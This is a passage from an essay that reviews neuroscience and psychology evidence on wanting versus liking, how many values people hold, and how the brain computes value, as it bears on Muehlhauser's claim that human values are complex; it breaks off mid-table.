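Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence, added a new study of animals that had lost their dopamine, and concluded that dopamine is not responsible for the pleasure of rewards. Rats with damaged dopamine neurons don't approach sweet food, but they still make facial expressions of liking when it is placed in their mouths. The same seems to be true of people. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and weakens motivation, but Sienkiewicz-Jarosz and colleagues (2005) found that patients enjoyed chocolate milk as much as other people did.

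Extra dopamine increases wanting without changing liking. Peciña and colleagues (2003) found that mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels pursued sweet rewards more keenly than ordinary mice, but their facial expressions didn't suggest that they liked the sweetness more.

People can rate wanting and liking separately, so human drug studies don't have to infer liking from facial expressions, as rat studies do. Tooming (2022), in *What does pleasure want?*, cites a study by Brauer and colleagues (2001) in which drugs that block dopamine reduced smokers' cravings for cigarettes but not their liking ratings. Muehlhauser cites similar results for amphetamine and cocaine. When researchers blocked dopamine or lowered it through diet, people wanted the drugs less but still enjoyed them. In other studies, people whose dopamine rose more after taking a drug wanted more of it but did not report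 liking it more.

These results are strong evidence that dopamine affects how much people want things without affecting how much they enjoy them. The treatments reduced wanting but didn't remove it, so the results don't show that anyone enjoyed a drug or a drink without wanting it at all.

### The salt experiments

Muehlhauser's most striking example is an animal that wants something it has never enjoyed. A very salty liquid normally disgusts rats, but it tastes good to them when their bodies are short of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so a laboratory rat has normally never been short of sodium and cannot know that such a liquid could taste good.

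Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, taught rats that a cue predicted an intensely salty taste, and then deprived them of sodium for the first time. Neurons in the ventral pallidum now fired strongly at the cue alone, before the rats had any chance to discover that salt tasted good. (Muehlhauser's post wrongly says that the researchers recorded this while feeding the rats salt, which would have given them that chance.)

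Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a matching change in behaviour. They trained 12 rats with three levers. Each time the salt lever slid into the cage, the rat received a solution three times as salty as seawater directly into its mouth. Another lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

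The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimicked a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the salt lever without salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, then sniffed it, nibbled it and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more active. Once their sodium levels recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

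Standard theories of learning can't easily explain such a sudden change. On those theories a cue has a stored value, which the animal revises only after experiencing what follows the cue. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed that the brain adjusts the stored value to suit the present state of the body. For the salt case, the pull of a cue is

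Ṽ = r + log κ + γV′

where r is the learned value of the reward that the cue predicts, V′ is the value of whatever comes later, and γ makes later events count for less. The new term is κ, a positive number that represents the state of the body. If the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula reduces to the standard theory.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, an unpleasant cue ends up with a learned value of about −1.3. If nothing that comes later matters, the cue becomes attractive once log κ exceeds 1.3, which means κ is above about 3.7. For ordinary hunger, they multiply r by κ instead of adding log κ. Multiplication can make a good thing more or less attractive, but it can't make a bad thing good, because a negative number times a positive number is still negative. The model describes the reversal well, but it doesn't explain how the brain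 works out that a lack of sodium should raise κ for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever.

The experiment refutes the idea that animals want only what they remember enjoying. The rats probably weren't acting on a prediction of pleasure either. In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, rats newly short of sodium had to taste salt again before they would perform actions that had previously produced it.

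But the experiment is weaker evidence that animals want things they don't enjoy. When the rats got the salt, they made forty times as many facial expressions of liking as on any earlier day, and over 80 per cent had already made such expressions at the lever. They wanted the salt before they had ever enjoyed it, but since they enjoyed it once they got it, even a hedonist would agree that they were right to want it.

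Wanting and liking may both have been responding to the same bodily need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that the taste of salt normally made rats' dopamine neurons less active. When the rats were short of sodium, the same taste produced more dopamine activity than sugar did. This shows how closely the systems for wanting and liking usually work together, though it doesn't show that dopamine causes the pleasure.

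### Rats that seek out electric shocks

A better example of wanting without liking would involve something that stays unpleasant. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, used a metal rod that gave rats an electric shock whenever they touched it. The researchers genetically altered neurons in each rat's central amygdala, a region that helps attach motivation to objects, so that laser light would activate those neurons. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod.

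Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, touched the rod a few times, kicked bedding at it and then kept away. They averaged 1.75 shocks a day over three days. Rats in which the light activated all types of neuron in the region averaged 13.9, and rats in which it activated only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor averaged 14.5. Both of these groups spent over a third of their time right beside the rod. When Nguyen and Berridge put a barrier in the way, these rats repeatedly climbed over it and got shocked again.

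Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the laser felt good enough to make the shocks worthwhile by letting the rats switch it on without any shock. About 40 per cent of the animals in the two groups never did, yet these rats had sought out the rod nearly as much as the others. This suggests that the rats weren't drawn to the rod because the laser felt good, but the test included only 11 rats that ignored the laser. The attraction mostly disappeared on a day when the laser was off, so the rats had not acquired a lasting taste for shocks. They may have wanted only the rod and put up with the pain to get to it. Even so, they clearly wanted contact with an object that gave them pain, and nothing suggests that they enjoyed it.

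Berridge co-authored most of the animal studies described here, and not all neuroscientists accept his interpretation. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that a single specification accounts for both the effort to get a reward and the emotion felt on receiving it. This would be simpler, because a want and a matching pleasure would not have to evolve separately for each goal. Rolls regards incentive salience as a conditioned tendency to approach things, which can influence deliberate action but is only part of motivation.

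Rolls could be right about where goals come from and the main experimental result would still stand, because a drug or a laser can act on only one of two systems even if both start from the same list of goals. His theory also gives little support to psychological hedonism. If an animal's goal is food, and pleasure is what it feels on getting the food, then pleasure was not the goal. Drugs, lasers and brain damage can still separate wanting from liking, but it is less clear how far the two separate in everyday life.

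### Muehlhauser's inference

Muehlhauser concluded from the evidence available in 2011 that "we desire more than pleasure", and that nobody could make a superintelligent machine safe just by telling it to maximise pleasure. He argued that hedonism is so tempting because wanting and liking signals often travel through the same neurons, which he compared to telephone and internet data on one wire. We therefore usually enjoy what we want, and assume that we wanted it for the enjoyment.

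The conclusion doesn't follow directly from the experiments, because the strength of a desire is different from its object. Suppose a mouse with extra dopamine works twice as hard for sugar that it enjoys no more than before. It might want something besides pleasure, or it might want the same pleasure as any other mouse, but more than the pleasure is worth. We can't tell which from the experiments on mutant mice or the drug ratings, because they measure only how much the animal or person wants the reward.

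Several readers raised related objections under the post. One suggested that dopamine normally signals that pleasure is coming, and that a drug which raises dopamine produces a false signal. On this view an addict's craving is a malfunction and is not evidence about human values. Another pointed out that people can want something by mistake, as when a child reaches into a fire, but don't seem able to like something by mistake. If so, a hedonist could say that liking is what matters and that wanting is an unreliable way of getting it.

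Berridge's own account of addiction supports the first of these objections. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how strongly a person is moved to choose something (decision utility), how good the person expects it to be (predicted utility), how good they remember it being (remembered utility) and how good it turns out to be (experienced utility). Usually these roughly agree. In what they call "irrational wants", decision utility rises far above predicted utility. An addict may then feel a powerful urge to take a drug even while knowing that it won't be very pleasant or worth it, and wishing to abstain.

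Berridge treats incentive salience as only one kind of desire, which works alongside habits and conscious expectations. He denies the traditional view that people want only what they judge to be best or most pleasant. But he doesn't claim that people value everything they "want" in this sense, and such a claim would be implausible. The salt-deprived rats gnawed on a metal lever, and no one would say that rats value metal levers for their own sake.

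In 2013, Berridge and the philosopher Richard Holton similarly argued that addicts can still crave a drug when they no longer enjoy it or believe it is worth having, but that they can sometimes resist the craving through self-control. An addict who resists is trying to act on their values against a desire they would rather not have.

### What the separation does show

The best reply to these objections is to give up the claim that cravings reveal what people value, and use cravings only as evidence against psychological hedonism. That theory applies to addicts too, even if their brains aren't working properly. If someone is moved to take a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy, and they aren't taking it to relieve discomfort, the theory is false of that person. Zhang and colleagues say that sensitised wanting can cause relapse long after withdrawal has ended, which makes relief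 from withdrawal an unlikely explanation in those cases.

The experiments also weaken the everyday evidence for hedonism, which is that people generally enjoy getting what they pursue. Hedonists explain this by saying that people pursue things for the enjoyment. But if separate systems for wanting and liking usually respond to the same things, people would enjoy most of what they pursued even if enjoyment was never their goal. Healthy animals also seem to pursue things without expecting pleasure. Many mammals seek a mate before they have ever had sex, so they can't remember its pleasure and are very unlikely to be predicting it.

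A hedonist can still claim that our considered desires, unlike our urges, are all for pleasure. Experiments on rats provide little evidence about that. The people who said they would give up some happiness for their family's sake provide better evidence, since they were reporting a considered choice. Muehlhauser's neuroscience is most useful as a supplement to such reports, because it removes one reason for assuming that these people must secretly be seeking pleasure.

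The distinction between wanting and liking does even less to show that people have many values. One of Muehlhauser's readers replied that a good enough pleasure machine would stimulate the brain systems for wanting and learning as well as liking. Another expected the next proposal to be a machine that maximises wanting. Neither proposal is attractive, and a world of unsatisfied cravings sounds much worse than a world of bliss. But the readers were right that separating two or three processes in the brain doesn't produce a long list of things people care about. That list would have to come from what people want and why, which a dopamine measurement doesn't show.

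### Can you enjoy something without wanting it?

Many philosophers have thought that pleasure at least makes us want more of it. The philosopher Uku Tooming denies this. He argues that if wanting and liking are separate processes, a person could enjoy a feeling without being motivated to continue it. He cites the Parkinson's patients, the smokers and the rats that like sugar but won't approach it. He also gives examples that don't depend on neuroscience, such as the pleasure of relief, which passes as the discomfort goes away. People don't seem motivated to prolong it.

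Tooming notes that this is a different question from whether psychological hedonism is true. Someone could believe that we desire only pleasure without believing that every pleasure makes us desire it. But hedonism is more appealing if pleasure automatically attracts us, because then it is easy to see how pleasure could motivate everything we do. If Tooming is right, pleasure can't motivate us without another system.

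Tooming admits that the laboratory evidence is not conclusive. The studies show less wanting with the same amount of liking, and he has to assume that wanting could fall to zero while the liking remained. Another difficulty comes from the philosopher Robert Shaver. Discussing the reverse case, in which people want stimulation they don't enjoy, he pointed out that wanting stimulation isn't the same as wanting the feeling it produces. Likewise, a smoker on a dopamine-blocking drug might lose interest in cigarettes but still want the pleasant feeling to last while smoking one. Tooming replies that there is no evidence for two separate motivational systems, one directed at things in the world and the other at feelings. That is reasonable, but a single system could still be directed at the cigarette on one occasion and at the feeling on another, and the smokers' ratings don't show which of the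 two they had stopped wanting.

Shaver was replying to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend value hedonism and had used the same research in 2014. Some philosophers define pleasure as any feeling that we want to continue. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that people can want a feeling to continue without enjoying it, so pleasure must be something more. Value hedonists can therefore accept the neuroscience and use it in their own arguments.

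## How many values do people have?

Psychologists have been listing what people want for about a century, and they still disagree about how long the list should be. In the 1930s McDougall proposed 13 instincts and Murray 44 "variables of personality". Maslow later named five kinds of need, and Cattell 16 basic drives. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017) collected these and many other lists and found no consensus among them.

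McDougall, Murray and Maslow worked mainly from theory, whereas most later researchers count values statistically. They gather a large set of items, such as "being wealthy" or "a world at peace", ask people how important each one is, and calculate how the ratings correlate. If people who rate wealth highly also tend to rate power highly, wealth and power go into the same group. Researchers usually use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that reproduce most of the correlations. They name each factor after the items that belong to it, and take the number of factors as the number of values.

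### The main counts

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of values that most researchers now use. He defines values as goals that guide a person's life across many situations and differ in importance. In 1992 he distinguished ten: benevolence towards people one knows, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues later divided the same range of values into 19 in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. For example, they split universalism into tolerance, concern for justice and care for nature, and added humility and "face", the wish to avoid humiliation. They first tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries.

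*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports a later, much larger test with 53,472 people. The questionnaire has 57 sentences, three for each value. Each sentence describes what is important to a person, and respondents say how much that person is like them. Schwartz and Cieciuch then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a grouping that researchers have already proposed.

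For 15 of the 19 values, answers to the three sentences agreed acceptably in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Humility did worst, with answers that agreed acceptably in only four groups. The model that separated achievement from two kinds of power fitted well in only 22 groups without adjustments, and it tended to fit worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people struggling to survive have less reason to make fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest. If so, the number of values people tell apart may vary between societies.

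The test could show that people distinguish the 19 values, but it couldn't discover a twentieth, because every sentence was meant to measure one of the 19. Schwartz had claimed in 1994 that his original ten covered all the main types of value that different cultures recognise. According to de Wet (2022), he checked this with almost 26,000 people in 44 countries and fit virtually all the items on lists from different cultures into his ten types. But he conceded that the question "cannot be answered definitively".

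Moral foundations theory covers only moral values. It began with five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality beyond the WEIRD*, developed a new questionnaire with data from 25 populations and found that fairness was two separate values, equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they deserve). This brought the total to six, with sanctity renamed purity. The respondents all had enough education to complete an online survey (PsyPost, *Decoding morality across cultures*, 2024).

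Talevich and colleagues took 161 motives from earlier theories and a study of personality, and asked 489 Americans to sort them into piles by similarity, ignoring their own values. The researchers counted how often people put each pair of motives in the same pile, and a computer program merged the most similar motives step by step. This produced 44 narrow groups, which combined into nine broader ones and finally into three: meaning, communion (relations with others) and agency (individual achievement). The researchers chose the 161 motives before the sorting began, so that number isn't evidence that people have 161 separate values. Three of the researchers, not the program, settled on the number 44, after what they call "a fair amount of discussion and debate".

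In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), the economists Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people to choose between things instead of rating or sorting them. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, 113 of which concerned the respondent's own life. About 4,600 Americans then chose between pairs of imaginary options. One option might offer somewhat better health and the other much more freedom, with everything else about equal. The economists used these choices to estimate how much weight people gave each aspect.

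Of the 113 personal aspects, 111 had a positive weight. The highest was for the overall well-being of the respondent and their family, followed by the family's happiness, the respondent's health, and being a good, moral person. Life satisfaction came 11th, and "how happy you feel" came 39th.

This doesn't mean that a typical person has 111 values. Each respondent made 11 personal choices involving at most six aspects each, so nobody considered more than 66 of the 113. The weights are also averages over everyone, and individuals can differ widely from them. When the same people voted on imaginary national policies, liberals gave the most weight to the condition of animals and the environment, while conservatives gave it the least.

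Newer studies have not settled on a number. Wilkowski, DiMariano and Peck (2025) had two large samples rate 359 short phrases from the most widely cited models of values and found five broad dimensions, according to Briefly's *The Five Core Values that Direct Your Life*. In *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) derived 15 motives from evolutionary theory, including hunger, lust, disgust and play, and found all but comfort in the answers of 500 people in the UK. Neuroscience News' *15 Key Motives Drive Human Behavior* reports another evolutionary study that found 15 motives in five categories.

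### Why the counts differ

Much of the disagreement is about how finely to divide the same values. Talevich and colleagues sorted a single set of answers into 44, nine and three groups. Schwartz thinks values blend into one another like colours on a colour wheel, so researchers can divide them into as few as two or as many as 19, depending on how much detail they need.

The finer divisions still carry information. *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, a study of 80,814 people, compared age groups on Schwartz's values at three levels of detail. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, reports that the finer values revealed far more about a person's stage of life than the broad ones alone. If two values change differently with age, merging them hides that difference.

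The choice of items also matters, because factor analysis can group only the items on the questionnaire. Hunger is on the evolutionary list but not among Schwartz's 19 values, which doesn't show that the people in his samples didn't care about eating. New items can split an old factor. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested the five original moral foundations in 30 societies and supported them, yet the later questionnaire divided fairness in two. The number of factors can therefore be consistent across many cultures and still increase when researchers ask more detailed questions.

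Finally, the studies ask people to make different kinds of judgement. Ratings of importance show which values people tend to hold together, while sorting by similarity shows which values have related meanings. If devout people also tend to care a great deal about their families, ratings of faith and family will correlate, but the same people would probably sort the two into separate piles.

### A worked example

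Factor analysis can make several values look like one. Suppose four people rate five things from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important):

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fairness | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Wealth | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Power | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Freedom from pain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The correlation between kindness and fairness is 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both values have an average rating of 4. People's ratings differ from that average by 2, 1, −1 and −2 for kindness, and by 1, 2, −2 and −1 for fairness. Multiplying these differences person by person and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by 10, the sum of the squared differences for either value, gives the correlation. Wealth and power also correlate at 0.8. Kindness and fairness each correlate negatively with wealth and power, at −0.8 or −1.

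The main pattern in the first four rows is therefore that Ana and Ben care more about other people, while Chloe and Dev care more about getting ahead. If you replaced Ana's and Ben's ratings with 5.5 for kindness and fairness and 2.5 for wealth and power, and did the reverse for Chloe and Dev, no rating would be wrong by more than half a point. This single dimension accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the four rows. But each person still cares to some degree about all four values.

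Freedom from pain drops out of the analysis. Everyone gives it a 6, so every difference from its average is zero, and the formula for its correlation with any other item becomes zero divided by zero. It is the most important item for the group, yet it can't belong to any factor. If a fifth person joined and gave it a 1, it would have correlations, even though nothing about the first four people had changed.

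This happens because factor analysis summarises how people differ. A value that everyone holds equally doesn't show up in the factors, however much they care about it. Researchers can still find such a value in the average ratings, which Schwartz and Cieciuch report separately. They can also detect it with Benjamin and colleagues' method, which estimates how much an aspect affects choices, whether or not people differ in how much they value it.

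### Two dimensions are not two values

In real data, many values fall along two broad dimensions. Schwartz and Cieciuch drew a flat map on which two values are close together if the same people tend to rate them highly. The 19 values formed a circle in exactly the order Schwartz had predicted. One dimension contrasts openness to change with conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition. The other contrasts self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, with self-transcendence, which includes benevolence and universalism.

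Earlier lists also seem to fit Schwartz's two dimensions. In *Commonalities of values and motives*, Bilsky and Janik re-analysed 17 of Murray's motives in 15 samples and found support for classifying them by the four ends of these dimensions. But researchers don't always find the same two dimensions. According to Talevich and colleagues, Grouzet and others studied 57 goals in 15 cultures and found one dimension running from intrinsic to extrinsic goals and another from self-transcendence to the physical self.

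The map's two dimensions describe the positions of 19 values relative to one another, much as latitude and longitude describe the positions of cities. A critic of the complexity of value thesis therefore can't use the map to show that people have only two values.

The map also leaves out some differences between people. Before drawing it, Schwartz and Cieciuch subtracted each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. This corrects for people who rate everything highly, but it also makes someone who cares passionately about all 19 values look the same as someone who cares mildly about all of them.

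Part of the pattern may come from language. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues used language models to turn the questionnaire's sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The embeddings reproduced the structure that researchers find in people's answers. So the circle may partly reflect which sentences have similar meanings, but the result is also consistent with people talking about values in ways that reflect which ones go together in their lives.

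The complexity thesis is about the Kolmogorov complexity of human values, which is the length of their shortest full description, including whatever everyone shares. None of these counts measures that. A tailor can fit most customers with a few measurements, but nobody could build a human body from them, because they leave out everything the customers have in common. Two dimensions of value likewise summarize only how people differ, and the summary is useful only to someone who already knows what kindness and power are.

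A long list is no better as evidence. Several of the 161 motives nearly repeat one another, such as "getting an education" and "obtaining an advanced educational degree". Even if none did, one short rule might still generate them all. Frankena's list has the same limitation.

### Are the listed values only means?

Someone who wants money, power and a good reputation might want all three only because they expect to be happier with them. A long list of values could therefore reflect a single final value. Most of the studies can't rule this out, because they don't include questions about why people want things.

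Schwartz's questionnaire asks whether someone who finds a goal important is like you, and you could say yes whether you wanted it as an end or as a means. The other values could all be means to pleasure even though hedonism typically ranks only ninth in importance among his 19 values, because he defines hedonism as "pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself", and a hedonist would also count the pleasures of friendship and achievement. Talevich and colleagues asked only which motives were similar, and their list includes "being on time" and keeping one's desk in order, which few people want for their own sake. Someone can also endorse loyalty or authority as a moral value while thinking that it matters only because it keeps a group together.

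The social psychologist Milton Rokeach distinguished terminal values from instrumental ones in the 1970s. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes his survey as having one list of 18 terminal values, or ultimate goals, and another of 18 instrumental values, or ways of behaving that help to achieve them. People rank each list separately. Rokeach himself decided which values were terminal, so the rankings show which of his ultimate goals people consider more important, but they can't show whether someone wants one of those goals only as a means to another.

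Benjamin and colleagues come closest to testing what people value for its own sake. They distinguish "fundamental" aspects of well-being from broader ones that combine several others, and they ask people to assume that anything not listed in the options stays about equal. This resembles Arbital's test for whether someone wants A only as a means to B. If you want money only for the security it brings, you have no reason to choose more money when your security will be the same either way. So an aspect that people wanted purely as a means should get a weight near zero.

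Power over other people, social status and having a higher income than others got weights near or below zero. We would expect this if people want them only as means to other things. The economists suggest that respondents may instead have reported the preferences they would like to have.

Financial security, however, came sixth. Some people may value it for its own sake, but it seems more likely that many respondents were thinking of what it would protect them from, even though they were told to keep everything else equal. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to do, especially when an option changes something as broad as overall well-being. The positive weights are therefore only suggestive evidence about final values.

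The list also counts some things more than once. Family happiness, for example, is presumably part of "the overall well-being of you and your family". When the economists left out 19 broad measures such as life satisfaction, the weights of the other 94 aspects hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old weights and the new. This suggests that the broad measures were not distorting the other weights, but those 94 aspects could still overlap with one another.

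They propose a way to test whether two values are separate or overlap. Suppose people would give up 3 units of health for a small increase in life satisfaction, and the same amount for a small increase in feeling that their life is worthwhile. If the two values are separate, people should give up about 6 units for both increases together. If they would give up only 4, the values overlap. Nobody can tell how many separate values the 111 positive weights represent until someone has run this test on many pairs.

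Some of the highest-ranked aspects are still hard to explain as means to a single end. Being a good, moral person came fourth, although the instructions told respondents to treat benefits such as feeling good or earning approval as equal unless the options described a difference. A hedonist who attributes the large weight to those benefits would have to assume that respondents ignored the instructions quite consistently. The same is true of health and freedom of choice, which came third and ninth. The study therefore makes it likely that people have at least several final values, even though it can't show that they have 111.

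## Does the brain compute one value or several?

Lists of 19 or 111 values depend on what people say about themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm also looked to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains assign value to options and choose between them. They concluded that neuroscience had shown human wants to be complex.

Since Milton Friedman's work in the 1950s, economists have said that people behave "as if" they were maximising a utility function, without claiming that anyone calculates one. Muehlhauser and Helm write that it was therefore a surprise when neuroscientists found neurons in primates whose firing rates track how much the animal expects to value each available action.

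Suppose a monkey can reach for a grape or a piece of apple. The neurons for reaching toward the grape fire 40 times a second, and those for the apple 35 times. In some situations the brain selects the action with the highest rate at the moment of choice, and in others it selects the first action whose rate passes a threshold. Firing rates vary randomly, so the monkey will sometimes take the apple even though its tastes haven't changed.

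Muehlhauser and Helm base their argument for complexity on how the brain arrives at an option's value, even though ending up with one number per option sounds like evidence for simplicity. They say that two different processes contribute to the number, that the brain may add up separate values for a thing's many properties, and that the result depends on a shifting reference point.

### Stored values and worked-out values

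The two processes are model-free valuation, which uses a stored average of an action's past rewards, and model-based valuation, which works out the action's likely results and what they are worth now. They usually produce similar values, but the values differ when the action's results or their worth changes.

Suppose a rat has pressed a lever many times for food worth 10, so both methods value the lever at 10. The food then becomes worthless, perhaps because the rat has eaten all it wants. The model-based value falls to 0 at once, because the lever produces food and the food is now worth nothing. The model-free value changes only when the rat presses the lever again, according to the rule

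new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.2, the value after one press is 10 + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 8. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, which many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons signal. After two presses the value is 6.4, and after ten it is still about 1.1. A rat that relied on the stored value would keep pressing for food it didn't want.

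After the first press, the two methods value the lever at 0 and 8. Both numbers estimate the same quantity, which is how much reward the lever will bring. They differ because one estimate is out of date, not because the methods use different standards of what is good for the rat.

A brain could also use a method in between, such as storing predictions of which events follow an action but working out what those events are worth each time it chooses. It would stop valuing the lever as soon as the food became worthless, but would be slow to adjust if the lever started producing something else. Adding this third method to the rat's brain wouldn't give the rat a third thing to want. Having several valuation systems therefore doesn't mean having several values, and Muehlhauser and Helm would need separate evidence that the systems pursue different ends.

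### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a game to detect both kinds of valuation in people (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). On each of 201 trials, 17 volunteers chose between two Tibetan characters. One character led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to a blue one, while the other usually led to blue. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances changed slowly, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

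The most informative trials are those in which a character leads to its less likely screen. For example, you might choose the character that usually leads to pink, land on blue instead, and win. Model-free valuation then favours the same character, because choosing it was followed by a win. Model-based valuation favours the other character, because it is more likely to lead to blue. If the win raises your estimate of the blue screen's value by 10 pence, the model-based value of the character you chose rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3 pence, and that of the other by 0.7 × 10 = 7 pence.

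As a group, the volunteers showed both patterns. The median weights that best fitted their choices were 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. Individuals varied a good deal, and only seven of the 17 clearly showed both patterns.

Daw and colleagues also scanned the volunteers' brains. They found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum, a region rich in dopamine, were a mixture of model-free and model-based, in proportions that matched the volunteers' choices. They had expected purely model-free errors, and concluded that the result challenged "the notion of a separate model-free learner". Muehlhauser and Helm cite the paper for the claim that different algorithms adjust the two kinds of value, but its brain results suggest that the two are less separate than that claim implies. Researchers still dispute those results, and the two kinds of prediction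 are hard to tell apart in a scan because they are correlated.

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, went further and questioned whether the volunteers' choices were model-free at all. They had set out to study habits, as they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. But their participants responded to rewards in ways that neither kind of learning could explain, and the researchers decided that people must have misunderstood the game.

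They therefore replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story. An early report, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), describes one version about magic carpets and another about spaceships, each of which gave a reason for the rare results. With the stories, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared. Computer simulations then showed that a player who always plans ahead but misunderstands the rules can look like a mixture of the two types. For instance, a player who lands on blue unexpectedly might think that the characters have swapped screens, and so choose the same character again to get back to blue. A researcher would count this choice as model-free.

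These results weaken the best-known evidence that people use both methods at once, but they don't show that people never use stored values. The story versions had only 21 and 24 participants, and the results come from only one game. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave people little incentive to plan. That also makes it a poor test of how people make important decisions. Other psychologists still find the distinction useful. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to switch between the two methods according to what a task demands.

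The dispute matters for a suggestion at the end of Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. People's choices are too inconsistent to fit any utility function, but each person may have a "hidden" one in the model-based system. The choices would then look inconsistent because the "blind" and "stupid" model-free system interferes, and researchers might be able to read the function directly from the brain.

This suggestion undercuts their use of the two systems as evidence for complex values. If model-free valuation only interferes with what people really want, it makes their behaviour more complex but not their values. If Hare and Feher da Silva are right, some of the inconsistency comes from planning with mistaken beliefs, so researchers would have to find out what a person believed before they could tell what that person wanted.

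### Is there a common scale?

People can choose between a meal and a concert ticket, although the two have little in common. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain does this by converting the value of every option to the same scale. The neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher defended the hypothesis in 2012. Most of the evidence for it concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the bottom of the frontal lobes, near the midline of the brain.

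*Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment in which Chib and colleagues scanned people making choices involving money, snacks and trinkets. Activity in one part of this region tracked how much people would pay, whichever type of good they were considering. Walasek and Brown reject the hypothesis, but their paper *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reports another result in its favour. When people had to trade money against looking at attractive faces, activity in part of the region tracked the rate at which they exchanged the two.

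Reviews that combine many experiments also give some support. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* reports a meta-analysis in which four brain areas were active when people valued rewards such as food and money. Only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value for each type of reward separately. A 2013 meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues suggested that some brain areas respond to how high or low an option's value is, while others respond to how important the option is. A large loss can be as important as a large gain, and an area that responds equally to both can't be the scale on which people compare them.

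However, activity in the same area doesn't prove that the brain uses the same scale. One region might contain separate groups of neurons for the value of food and the value of money, and a scanner that averages over both groups would show activity for either. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* looked for a shared code by checking whether activity patterns represented value in the same way when people chose for themselves or for someone else, and in different tasks. The ventromedial region responded to value in all these cases, but the researchers detected a shared code only in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies higher up.

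Moral and financial choices may also rely on different brain areas. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* found that the values people put on moral options correlated specifically with activity in areas including the right temporoparietal junction, while financial values correlated specifically with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. But the researchers looked for areas that responded more to one kind of value than to the other. That method would miss an area that responded equally to both, so the result doesn't rule out a common scale at a later stage.

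The choice of task can also affect the results. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that mixing different tasks and types of goods can distort which areas seem to carry value. They limited their meta-analysis to one kind of auction, in which people do best by bidding exactly what an item is worth to them. This makes the studies easier to compare, but it also requires participants to put a price on every item. If these experiments find a common scale, the auction might have produced it, and people might not use one when nobody asks them for a price.

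### Choosing without a common scale

In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against the idea that the brain stores economic values at all. Walasek and Brown similarly argue that people compare things only by particular "covering values", which depend on their goals at the time. Their example is a university choosing between two job candidates. One has a research score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has a research score of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university can tell who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but Walasek and Brown think there is no further scale for judging whether 22 points of research outweigh 3 points of teaching.

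People could still choose by counting the respects in which each option is better, but this sometimes leads in a circle. Walasek and Brown rank three flats, with 1 as the best:

| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

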